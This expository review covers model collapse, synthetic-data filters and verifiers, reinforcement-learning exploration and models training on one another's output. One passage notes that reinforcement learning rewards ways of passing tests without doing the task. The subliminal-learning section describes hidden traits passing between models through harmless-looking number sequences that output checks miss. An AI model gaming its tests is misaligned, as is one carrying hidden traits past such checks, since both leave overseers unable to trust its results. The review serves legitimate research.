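Developers who train a model on an earlier model's output usually generate more text than they need, score it and keep only part of it. Le treats such a filter as a rule for whom to copy and sorts filters by where their information comes from. A filter that keeps text resembling existing text works like conformist copying. One that keeps whatever a reward model rates highly works like payoff-biased copying and narrows the output much as preference tuning does. A filter that tests each output against the world, for example by running a program, works like critical learning, and only this kind can add information that neither the models nor their raters had.

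### Filters that keep typical text

Le tested filters based on resemblance in lineages that received no fresh data. In each generation, OPT-125m generated 8,000 passages of 64 tokens, and the next generation trained on the 4,000 to which the model had assigned the highest probability. After ten generations, the lineage retained 5% of its rare words, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half and 59% without a filter. The models' writing also became very repetitive, with 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words instead of 940.

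A passage that contains a rare word usually gets a lower probability, so it is less likely to pass the filter. Even a weak bias compounds over repeated rounds. If a filter lowers a word's frequency by a fifth in every round, about a tenth of the original frequency remains after ten rounds.

Le tried more filters on the trigram models trained on Darwin. Each kept half of the generated text, and the lineages ran for 12 generations:

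| What the filter kept | Rare words left | Growth in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (no filter) | 20% | 7.7 times |
| A random half | 20% | 7.7 times |
| Sentences most probable under the model itself | 24% | 7.9 times |
| Sentences most probable under a model of human text | 2% | 11.2 times |
| Sentences sharing most phrases with human text | 3% | 107.5 times |
| Sentences with rare words | 56% | 12.3 times |

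Filtering the output by its similarity to human text made the results much worse, because the sentences most similar to human text are made of its most common phrases. Favouring rare words preserved more of them but also kept the errors around them, so the models predicted human text less well than without a filter. Filtering by the model's own probabilities did little harm here, unlike with OPT-125m, probably because a trigram model ranks whole sentences less sharply.

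### Why detectors of machine text can help

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, also selected text by its appearance, but with the opposite result. They repeatedly fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on unlabelled mixtures of Wikipedia text and model output. A detector estimated the probability q that a machine had written each passage. The researchers then drew passages for training with a chance proportional to

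(1 − q)^b,

where b is a constant of at least 1 that corrects for the detector's tendency to classify too much text as machine-written. The detector was right 86% of the time on subjects and a model it had not seen in training.

After nine rounds, perplexity was lower than after training on the whole mixture in all 12 combinations of model, sampling method and data mix. The reduction was 26% in one case and between 1.5 and 7.4% in the others. When half of the mixture was human text, the method also beat training on the human half alone. The larger amount of data may explain part of this advantage, because the method drew three times as many passages as the human half contained.

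One reason the results differ is that detectors and likelihood filters tend to prefer opposite kinds of text. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) write in *SynthSentry* that statistical detectors rely on generated text being unusually probable under a reference language model. These detectors therefore reject much of what a likelihood filter would keep. Le describes the detector as closer to an anti-conformist filter.

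But a preference for unusual text is not enough, as Le's filter for rare words shows. A more important difference is that Drayson and colleagues always had some human text to find, while Le's filters had none. If human passages are w times as likely to be drawn as machine passages, a detector raises the fresh share from f to

wf / (wf + 1 − f).

With w = 5, a fresh share of 50% becomes 83%, and 10% becomes 36%. A fresh share of zero stays zero, and the detector can only pick the least machine-like output. Drayson and colleagues tested the method only on mixtures with human text, so their experiments don't show that it would work for a lineage without any.

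A detector also classifies text by who wrote it, not by whether it is true, so it would reject a correct proof by a model and accept an outdated page by a person. It can misclassify human writing too. Legal, clinical and programming texts are naturally repetitive, so Myakala and colleagues calibrate their method separately for each field. With a simple threshold, the method flagged about four times as much clean text as they had intended.

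### How good a verifier has to be

A verifier accepts or rejects an output according to whether it seems correct. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how reliable it has to be when each question has two possible answers. Let p be the share of generated answers that are wrong, φ the chance that the verifier keeps a right answer and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. The selected data contain more right answers than wrong ones if

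(1 − p)φ > pψ, or equivalently p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

Feng and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and under certain assumptions about its distribution, a simple classifier trained on the selected answers becomes perfectly accurate if p is below this limit and learns the opposite of the truth if p is above it. Without a verifier, ψ and φ are equal, so the generator can be wrong up to half the time. With a verifier that keeps every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones, it can be wrong up to 80% of the time.

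The ratio ψ/φ depends on both the generator and the verifier. If the verifier learned from the same sources as the generator, it will tend to accept the generator's mistakes, which raises ψ. A model that is good at the task isn't necessarily a good verifier. In an experiment on news summaries, Feng and colleagues had Llama-3 select among summaries by Llama-2. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but training on its selection worked about as well as training on a random selection.

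Another experiment shows how much a model can gain from a good verifier. The researchers trained a small transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, which describe how a matrix stretches space, for 5 × 5 matrices. An answer counted as right if it was within 1% of the truth. The model's first answer was right 20.2% of the time. The model could often produce a right answer without being able to identify it. At least one of 50 candidates was right in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability was right in only 19.2%.

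A new model trained on 10 million unverified answers did worse than the original model, despite having 50 times as many examples. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The researchers then made the verifier worse by letting some wrong answers through at random. Training was still worthwhile until about half of them got through. The formula would give a limit of about a quarter, since the generator was wrong 80% of the time. The difference is plausible because the formula treats every wrong answer as the opposite of the right one, whereas many wrong answers here were nearly correct. About two thirds of the model's first answers were within 2% of the truth.

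In the news experiment, the best verifier compared each generated summary with one written by a journalist. Training on the top eighth of the generated summaries gave a better model than training on all 307,000 human ones. But this verifier needed a human summary of every article, so the result shows what perfect selection could achieve, not how to train a model without human summaries.

### The verifier's knowledge as a limit

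Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, followed the process over many rounds. Their theory uses linear regression, where θ stands for the numbers that the model has to learn. The verifier has its own estimate, θ_c, and accepts an example if it is close enough to what θ_c predicts. Rejecting outlying examples makes the next model less dependent on chance but also pulls it towards θ_c. After k rounds, apart from random error, the expected squared distance between the model and the verifier is at most

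ρ^(2k) · (initial expected squared distance),

where ρ is between 0 and 1. If each round of training uses more data than the last, without limit, the random error disappears and the model ends up with exactly the verifier's beliefs. A stricter verifier brings it there sooner but doesn't change where it ends.

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 0, the model's first estimate is −2 and the verifier's estimate is 1. If every round removes 10% of the distance between model and verifier, the model's estimate after k rounds is 1 − 3 · 0.9^k. It gets close to the true value after about ten rounds, then moves away as its error approaches 1. A developer who stopped after ten rounds would conclude that the method works very well. If the model's first estimate had been 0.5, verification would have made it worse from the start.

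Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on only 500 real images of handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. In each round they kept the 10% of images of each digit that a verifier found most realistic. The generator's best score was 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images scored 17.6. The best verifier had itself learned from all 60,000 images, so the generator it filtered for benefited indirectly from more than the original 500. Weaker verifiers led to smaller gains, and with some of them the images eventually got worse.

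Early gains can also disappear if the amount of data doesn't grow. In the mathematics experiments of *Spend Wisely* (2025), models trained on the same number of filtered examples each round improved at first and then got worse. The results were steadier when the number of examples grew. In the theory of Yi and colleagues, random error likewise disappears only if the amount of data keeps growing.

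The theory also suggests a limit to the quality filter that Guo and colleagues used, because a lineage that relies on a larger model's judgments would eventually acquire that model's biases.

### Correcting instead of rejecting

A verifier that finds nothing good enough leaves the developer with no data. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* examines the alternative of repairing each output before training on it. In the theory, a correction of strength γ replaces the generator's distribution with a mixture of one part generator and γ parts ideal model. The stability condition of Bertrand and colleagues then becomes

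λ(1 + Lε/α) < (1 + γ)/(2 + γ),

where λ is still the amount of synthetic data per unit of real data. The right-hand side is 1/2 without correction, 2/3 when γ is 1, and close to 1 when γ is very large. Even a perfect correction therefore only doubles the amount of synthetic data for which this theorem guarantees stability.

The experiments suggest that the theorem is too conservative. The researchers used a model that generates human movements from descriptions such as "get down on all fours and crawl across the floor". Its mistakes included feet that slid or passed through the ground. To correct them, a program made a simulated body imitate each movement as closely as the laws of physics allowed. The researchers started from 64 recorded movements and added an equal number of synthetic ones in each of 50 generations. Without correction, the movements became less varied and some no longer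 matched the description, but with it, the model did about as well as one trained only on the recordings.

The simulator supplied knowledge of physics that the generator lacked, but it couldn't check whether a movement matched its description. That information had to come from the recordings, which stayed in every training set. The same paper reports better digits after the researchers replaced each synthetic image with the most similar of 16 average images of that digit. This correction is conformist because it leaves at most 16 synthetic versions of each digit, and it would probably have destroyed variety if the real images hadn't remained in the training data.

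### Reinforcement learning as exploration

Filtering and correction improve the text that later models copy. In reinforcement learning on tasks with an automatic test, the model itself explores, which takes computing time. But its exploration starts from copying, since pretraining on human text determines which solutions the model is likely to try.

The method needs occasional successes. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, there is an 85% chance that 16 attempts will all fail, which leaves the usual training methods with nothing to reinforce.

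### New solutions or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether such training finds solutions that the original model could not have found. They often measure this by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models did better when given many. The base models could also already produce the reasoning that led the trained models to correct answers. The paper concludes that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, whereas distillation from a stronger teacher can add new ways of reasoning.

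A made-up test shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 50% chance of solving each of the easier 60% of problems on any attempt, and a one in 50 chance of solving each of the rest. Training raises the first rate to 95% and lowers the second to one in 2,000. The share of problems solved then rises from 31% to 57% with one attempt per problem, but falls from nearly 100% to 65% with 256 attempts. Training has made the model more reliable on the easier problems but less able to solve the harder ones.

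Pass@k can overstate the base model's ability, however. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition often used as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 23% of its problems within 256 attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected in 2025 that base models often reach the right number by faulty reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the trained models kept their advantage at large k.

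In another reply from 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that training on a planned sequence of tasks can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

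The arithmetic of long solutions supports these replies. If a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each right 10% of the time, it solves the whole problem once in ten billion attempts, so training on the whole problem would practically never find a solution. But if the model learns the individual steps from easier problems and gets each right 90% of the time, it solves the whole problem in 35% of attempts. For a user, a chance of one in ten billion is the same as not having the solution, even if one could say that the solution was already in the base model's distribution because almost any text has some probability there.

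The dispute is therefore partly about how many attempts a model can take and still count as able to solve a problem. The 2025 results are good evidence that ordinary training often just makes familiar solutions more likely, but they don't show that this is a limit of reinforcement learning in general.

### Why a model's attempts become alike

Exploration works less well when all attempts are similar. The usual measure of variety is entropy,

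H = −Σ p log p,

summed over the possible next tokens. It is 0.69 if a model chooses evenly between two tokens, and 0.06 if it chooses one of them 99% of the time. During reinforcement learning, entropy often drops sharply at an early stage, which researchers call entropy collapse. Further training then brings little improvement, because the model rarely tries anything new.

This can happen even when the test scores all right answers equally. Suppose a model gives right answer A 40% of the time, right answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. Training strengthens A more because the model produces it more often. In the simplest version, with one adjustable number per answer, each right answer's number grows at a rate proportional to the answer's current probability. By the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, A has 96% and B only 3%, so A has gone from four times as common as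 B to about 30 times as common.

A common safeguard makes this worse. To keep training stable, many methods stop rewarding a change once a token's probability has risen by more than 20% in one update. A token with a probability of 90% never reaches this limit, but one with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2%. DAPO, a training method published in 2025 by Qiying Yu and colleagues, raises the limit to 28%. The higher limit prevented the collapse in entropy and raised a 32-billion-weight model's score on the 2024 AIME from 36% to 38%. That gain is less than one of the competition's 30 problems, so the effect on entropy is more convincing than the effect on accuracy.

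### Evidence from mathematics

The mathematical results of 2026 show that models can discover things they could not have copied from any human text. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

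Only a minority of the successes are counterexamples, which a lucky search might find. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report a similar share, 21%, for the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October.

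OpenAI's release also shows why testing matters. Its model tried about 4,000 open problems, and more than nine in ten attempts produced nothing worth releasing. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts used as much computing, the cost per success would be about 11 times higher, still little compared with the years that people spend on such problems. In Rogers' model, lowering the cost of exploring is one of the few changes that raise the average payoff.

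The models still rely heavily on copied methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises one of his own techniques, and two papers that used it, in the solutions to two of OpenAI's problems that "could not be farther apart". He also says that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they reuse. A theorem proved by an old method is still new if no one had proved it before.

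These results don't settle the debate about pass@k, because they don't compare the models with their base versions or separate the effect of training from that of long runs with many attempts. For a lineage of models, it matters more that the proofs are now available as new training data, which won't become outdated because the proofs will remain valid.

### Where tests are expensive or missing

Many software flaws are also easy to confirm by making the program fail. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that most of the additional flaws disclosed that year in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used pieces of internet software, showed a sign of AI involvement. In Firefox and Microsoft products, AI received credit for only a small share of the increase. The paper adds that progress is harder to measure in mathematics, because the number of results is a poor guide to their value.

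A test helps most when checking an answer takes much less effort than finding it. Mathematics is an extreme case, since a program can quickly check a proof that took people decades to find. In medicine, checking can take nearly as much effort as finding. A model can propose a thousand treatments in an hour, but finding out whether one of them prolongs life requires a trial with patients that may last years. When checking is this hard, critical learning loses most of its advantage over exploring from scratch.

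The obstacle to checking a model's output differs from field to field. Nobody can check a forecast until the event has happened. A claim about an eighteenth-century village may depend on a parish register that nobody has scanned. Checking who runs a company takes a minute, but someone has to do it again whenever the answer may have changed. Yi and colleagues give image quality and open-ended writing as examples where any single score is subjective. Developers can use human ratings in these cases, but the ratings measure what people like.

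Even a good test covers only what its designers thought to include. A program can pass all its tests and still fail in use. A proof checker verifies only the formal statement it is given, so someone must check that this statement matches the original problem. Reinforcement learning makes such gaps more serious because it reinforces any behavior that passes, including ways of passing without doing the task.

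Models with the right equipment could explore more of the world, for example by running laboratory instruments or asking people questions. Searching the web is a weaker substitute, because most of what a search finds has been copied from other sources. New training data on local news, living conditions, unscanned archives and most medical evidence still depends largely on people who collect the information firsthand.

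## Many models training on one another's outputs

Most theories of model collapse describe a single lineage of models trained on fresh data and the lineage's own earlier output. But text from many models mixes on the web, and developers also deliberately train on the output of other companies' models. This exchange can help because one model may retain information that another has lost. It can also spread one model's faults to the rest and make models more alike.

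### Models as a network

*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the stability analysis of Bertrand and colleagues to any number of models. Each model i trains on its own real data plus λ_i units of synthetic data per unit of real data. A weight w_ij gives the share of this synthetic data that comes from model j, so each model's weights add up to one. These weights define a network with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output.

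Suppose that the models have reached a resting point, where retraining no longer changes them, and that something slightly disturbs model j. In the next round the disturbance reaches model i through j's output and changes it by at most β_i · w_ij times the original disturbance. Here β_i is model i's amplification factor,

β_i = λ_i M_i / (α_i + λ_i(α_i − L_i ε_i)).

α_i measures how sharply the model's fit to its real data worsens as its weights move, and M_i measures how strongly changes in the source models affect its training. The term L_i ε_i grows with the distance between the model's real data and the output it learns from. Without synthetic data β_i is zero, and it rises as λ_i rises.

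The products β_i · w_ij form a matrix, diag(β)W, which limits the effect of one round on all the models at once. If its spectral radius (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1, the network returns to its resting point after a small disturbance.

For example, let model A have a β of 1.2 and model B a β of 0.5:

| Source of each model's synthetic data | Spectral radius | Meets the condition |
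|---|---|---|
| Only its own output | 1.2 | No |
| Half its own, half the other's | 0.85 | Yes |
| Only the other's output | 0.77 | Yes |

Model A fails the condition on its own. If each model trains only on the other's output, a disturbance in A is at most half as large when it reaches B, and then grows by a factor of at most 1.2 on its way back to A. Two rounds therefore multiply it by at most 0.6, or √0.6 ≈ 0.77 per round, so B stabilises A. But if A's factor were 2.5, two rounds could multiply a disturbance by 1.25, and B, which meets the condition on its own, would be part of a pair that fails it. The example holds each β fixed, although in the theory β depends partly on whose output a model trains on.

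In larger networks, the same multiplication applies to every closed loop. If the product of β_i · w_ij around any one loop reaches 1, the whole network fails the condition, no matter how stable the other models are. If every step has the same effect, long loops are no worse than short ones.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it may still be stable. Wei and colleagues show this with four very simple simulated models, one of which is 1.8 times as sensitive as the others. If each model learns only from itself, the sensitive one becomes unstable once synthetic data make up 56% of its training data. If all four learn equally from one another, the network stays stable up to 83%, although the condition still guarantees stability only up to 56%.

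### How exchange reduces differences

Models that train on each other's output also become more alike. Suppose two models each train half on their own real data and half on the other's output. One topic is absent from model A's real data but makes up 30% of model B's. If both models reproduce their training data perfectly, A's share of the topic is half of B's, and B's is the average of 30% and A's. The shares settle at 10% for A and 20% for B. The gap narrows from 30 percentage points to 10 because A learns about the topic and B becomes less specialised.

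Wei and colleagues prove a general version of this for symmetric networks, in which any two models use each other's output equally:

variance between models' outputs ≤ variance between their real data / (1 + λμ₂)².

μ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of I − W, measures how well connected the network is. It is zero if the network consists of separate groups and 2 for the pair in the example. With λ = 1, the variance falls to a ninth, which matches a gap one third as wide. The result also requires every model to use the same λ and to match its training mixture perfectly. Without these assumptions, they prove only a much weaker bound, which always allows at least twice the variance of the real data and so doesn't establish that differences shrink.

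Their experiments with image generators mostly agree with the theory. They repeatedly retrained four generators on mixtures of CIFAR-10 photographs and generated images. When all four had the same photographs, image quality fell as the synthetic share rose, and how fast it fell depended on the pattern and strength of exchange between generators. In another test, one generator had photographs of all ten categories and the others had only two or three categories each, such as cats and deer. The generators' outputs became more alike as the synthetic share rose and the network became denser.

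Isolated generators were an exception. With a lot of synthetic data, their outputs could become more different because each deteriorated in its own way, so differences between models don't always show that a population has preserved its knowledge. The image results also come from single runs, because retraining takes a lot of computation. A less computationally demanding test used artificial data, with three runs per condition. One of its four generators was of an unreliable type, and all four did worse when that generator was part of the strongest loops.

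### One model or sixteen

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models have an advantage over one, even if exchange makes them more alike. They kept the total amount of text fixed, dividing 800,000 tokens from Wikipedia equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model, either OPT-125m or GPT-2. After fine-tuning on its part, each copy wrote continuations of passages from that part. They pooled and shuffled all the output, divided it equally among the copies for the next round, and repeated this for ten rounds.

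Each group's score was its models' average perplexity on unseen Wikipedia text, averaged over all rounds so far. A single model was best over the first three rounds with OPT-125m and the first two with GPT-2. Over ten rounds, a group of four was best with both. The group of sixteen started badly, because each model had seen only a sixteenth of the text, but it improved while the single model got worse. The best group size kept rising as the OPT-125m experiment continued to 20 rounds. With larger models of about 350 million weights, a group of sixteen was best over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of each round's text with original human text helped the single model most but hardly changed the best group size.

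These results are compatible with the homogenising effect. A model can use the pooled text to regain something it has lost or learn something it never knew, as model A did in the example above. But each transfer also makes the models more alike, gradually reducing the differences that make exchange useful. Hodel and West found that the spread of perplexity across passages and models was wider in larger groups but narrowed between the first and last rounds in every group, which suggests that using several models can delay the narrowing but not stop it.

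It is less clear why dividing the data should help. Chance losses don't explain it. For example, if a word occurs once in every 1,000 words on average, a sample of 1,000 words misses it 37% of the time. If two models get 500 words each, each misses it 61% of the time, and both miss it 37% of the time, the same as before. Two models with 1,000 words each would both miss it only 14% of the time, but that requires twice as much text.

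Another possibility is that models in a large group deteriorate slowly because each trains on less bad text per round. Hodel and West checked this by retraining a single model on smaller amounts of its own output, and its perplexity followed a similar course. Two identical models that each had the full dataset also did no better than one, which is unsurprising because the models generated text without randomness and so wrote nearly the same thing.

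Pairing different models helped even when the researchers didn't divide the data. OPT-125m did better when it exchanged text with GPT-2 than with another OPT-125m, and GPT-2 did better with OPT-125m than with another GPT-2. The two models were pretrained on different text, so each could probably supply something the other lacked. In the main experiment, dividing the data may have helped mainly by making identical models different.

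When Hodel and West trained a fresh copy of OPT-125m, it reached similar perplexity on the output of one model or sixteen, so the pooled text itself was no better. The benefit therefore seems to depend on models keeping their weights from round to round and training on text unlike their own. A developer who trains each model from scratch might not get it. The experiment also used human passages as prompts in every round, and perplexity is a poor measure of whether rare facts survive.

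### Which patterns of exchange cause collapse

Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, also treat models as a network, but they study when the models collapse. By their definition, a model collapses if its error grows without limit relative to that of the same kind of model trained on the same amount of real data. They call a source stable if it doesn't learn from any model. An archive of human text is stable, and so is a model that nobody updates.

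A learning model collapses if no chain of arrows connects it to a stable source, or if it learns from a collapsing model, directly or through others. All other models avoid collapse. Wu and colleagues prove this for linear regression and, with very large samples, for a broad class of statistical estimators. They assume that every source supplies at least a minimum share of a learner's data and that training sets don't grow too quickly.

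In one of their examples, three models train only on one another's output, and a fourth trains on human text and the output of one of the three. All four collapse, even if human text makes up most of the fourth model's data. In the single-lineage theories, by contrast, a large enough share of fresh data prevents collapse. The outcomes differ because a single lineage's fresh data also improve the model that generates its synthetic data, while here no fresh data reach the first three models.

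This kind of collapse can be very slow. In the regression model of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a lineage without fresh data has 100 times its initial squared error after 100 generations. A model that takes a tenth of its data from such a lineage and the rest from people picks up only a hundredth of the lineage's error, so its own error would take about 100 generations to double.

Small changes to a network can also have large effects. In another example, a fixed model teaches a family of models, and none of them collapses. If its developer then retrains it on the output of a student that has learned only from it, the two form a closed loop with no outside source, and every model in the family collapses, including one that also receives human text.

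Avoiding collapse in this sense doesn't make models accurate. A family that learns from one frozen model can keep that model's errors indefinitely and never learn about anything that has changed since the frozen model was trained.

The two network theories also have different conditions for stability. In regression, a model averages what it learns from its sources and can't amplify their errors, so stability depends on whether stable sources reach the network in the right places. Wei and colleagues' models can amplify disturbances, so a network may become unstable even when every model trains partly on real data.

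Models that learn from the web are unlikely to be completely isolated from human text. But a developer who buys or generates synthetic data has reason to ask where the model that wrote it gets its information. The developer can't fully determine this from the share of human text in their own training set, even if that share is high.

### Traits that pass between models unnoticed

Models can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the training text, as in the owl experiment mentioned earlier, from *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Cloud and colleagues trained the student only on sequences of numbers from the teacher, discarding any output that contained anything else. The student started from the same base model as the teacher.

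The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could change all the weights, and 87% of the time when training changed them only through a rank-1 adapter, a very small add-on. Adapters are commonly used to reduce the computing resources that fine-tuning needs.

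*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) concludes that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA adapters. Feng and colleagues disagree, because they found that other constraints on training, such as a penalty for large changes to the weights, also strengthened the effect. More data strengthened it too, as long as the examples were new. Training all the weights took vastly more examples to produce the effect than training a small adapter did. In these experiments, such constraints increased unwanted influence, though developers might expect them to limit it.

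Other researchers have reproduced the effect, but not in every model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed to students in all eight new tasks tested with a Qwen model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports a much larger effect in Qwen than in Google's Gemma, and essentially none in Ministral.

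A shared base model seems to matter because the trait lies in how a particular set of weights reacts to a prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect to the student learning a direction in its internal activity that has a similar effect to the teacher's instruction. It found no transfer from OLMo to Qwen or from Qwen to OLMo. For example, Qwen students of a cat-loving OLMo teacher chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training.

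Transfer may not depend entirely on the models sharing a base model. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer of number-based traits between different base models. In a related method, the teacher answers ordinary instructions, and researchers remove answers that mention the trait. Traits can also pass between unrelated models this way, probably because the remaining answers contain faint clues that a careful reader could notice.

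Hidden traits are therefore most likely to spread among successive models from one company or among the many open models that start from the same base. Checking the output for errors wouldn't catch these traits, because a sequence of numbers can pass on a preference for cats without containing a mistake. Most of these experiments used harmless preferences and teachers deliberately given a strong bias, so they give little indication of how much of a trait passes between models in ordinary training.

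### Models that make the same mistakes

The benefits of having many models also depend on whether they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. If models picked wrong answers at random, the two sets of results would look quite different:

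| Collection of results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

On Hugging Face, having the same developer raised agreement between models by about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. *Artificial Hivemind* found a different kind of similarity, in which models gave similar answers to questions that have many good answers.

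The agreement is somewhat less surprising than the chance figures suggest, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would often choose the same ones too. As models improve, the questions they still get wrong may also be those with an especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. The study also doesn't establish that models copied their errors from each other, since they may have learned the same misconception from the same human text.

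Shared errors, whatever their cause, make it less useful to ask several models the same question. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, their majority answer would be right more than 99% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

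Shared errors also weaken the filters that developers use on synthetic data. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company.

In a simulation of hiring, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Some of this agreement between models is probably justified, since different models should reject an unqualified applicant. But when one model underrates an applicant, the others are also more likely to underrate them.

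### Distillation between companies

Companies also train models on their competitors' output. In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in violation of the American companies' terms of use. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but call these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy.

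It is unclear how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. Even 10 billion tokens of distilled text would be less than a thousandth of the 15 trillion Meta used to train its third Llama model, so distilled text can't have replaced ordinary pretraining data. But a small amount of well-chosen text can matter much more in fine-tuning, especially if it contains a stronger model's worked solutions to difficult problems.

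The agencies say that distillation greatly reduces the time and money needed to train a leading model. If so, distillation is attractive for the same reason as copying in Rogers' model, because companies that copy benefit from exploration that others have paid for. A company that only copied would usually stay behind the companies it copied, since it couldn't copy an ability before another model had it. It might still overtake each of them by combining their strengths, and the agencies accuse the Chinese companies of trying to copy the best abilities of each American model.

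But the accusation doesn't show that the Chinese companies would stop improving without American models. A company can copy some abilities and develop others, for example by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic tests. Copying also goes in more than one direction, since other laboratories have used DeepSeek R1's reasoning in their pretraining data. Better evidence would come from training two otherwise identical models, one with distilled text and one without, or from checking whether the gap between Chinese and American models widens after American companies block access.

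It is also unclear whether copying makes the leading companies explore less. Rogers' explorers can't charge for their discoveries or keep them secret, but AI companies can do both for a while, so they earn money from a new model before others copy it. If competitors copied new abilities almost immediately, the leaders would have less reason to pay for research, but the agencies' advisory gives no evidence that this has happened.

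## People who learn from an AI that learned from people

Most theories of model collapse take the supply of fresh data as given, but that supply depends on how many people still find things out for themselves instead of asking an AI. Rogers' model describes a similar choice between learning for oneself and copying other people, but people can now copy an AI as well.

### An AI that knows what the average person knows

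In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) added an AI to a simulation of Rogers' model. Some of the 1,000 simulated people explore, while others copy either a random person or the AI. The right behaviour changes in 1% of rounds. Exploring works 66% of the time and carries a 5% penalty, which the simulation combines into a success rate of 0.95 × 0.66 = 0.627. Copying carries no penalty. After every round, the simulation sets the AI's chance of being right to the share of the population that is right. People with the right behaviour survive the round with probability 0.93 and the rest with probability 0.85. Newcomers replace the dead and inherit the survivors' way of learning.

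If everyone explores, 58% of the population (0.627 × 0.93) has the right behaviour at the end of a round. The long-run share was also 58% when copying and the AI were both available. It stayed there when Collins and colleagues increased the penalty for copying people or made copying less reliable, which should have made the AI more attractive.

The AI doesn't help because asking it is no better than copying a random person. If 58% of people are right, both sources are right about 58% of the time. A real model could do better if it learned to give more weight to people who had tested their answers, but the simulated AI can't tell who has tested and who hasn't.

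### Which interventions raise the average

In the 2026 journal version, Collins and colleagues describe their interventions as levers available to the people involved in human–AI interactions. The first was to block the AI whenever exploring was more likely to succeed. People then used the AI much less, but the population wasn't right any more often. The rule can't identify which of the AI's answers are wrong, because it only compares the average success of exploring with that of the AI, and these averages are already equal at Rogers' equilibrium.

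Critical learning, with the AI as the source, did raise the long-run level. Collins and colleagues' formula implies that if everyone learned this way, about 89% of the population would be right when the world changes in 1% of rounds, and 71% when it changes in half of them. The maximum is 93%, because the newcomers at the end of each round haven't learned anything yet. These figures assume that people recognise a wrong answer without effort. Collins and colleagues mention that the EU's AI Act requires that users can override an AI system's output, but that helps only if users can tell when they should override it.

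They also varied how often the AI updated in a population of critical learners. The population did worse when updates were less frequent than a certain threshold, especially in a fast-changing world, but increasing the frequency beyond that threshold made almost no difference.

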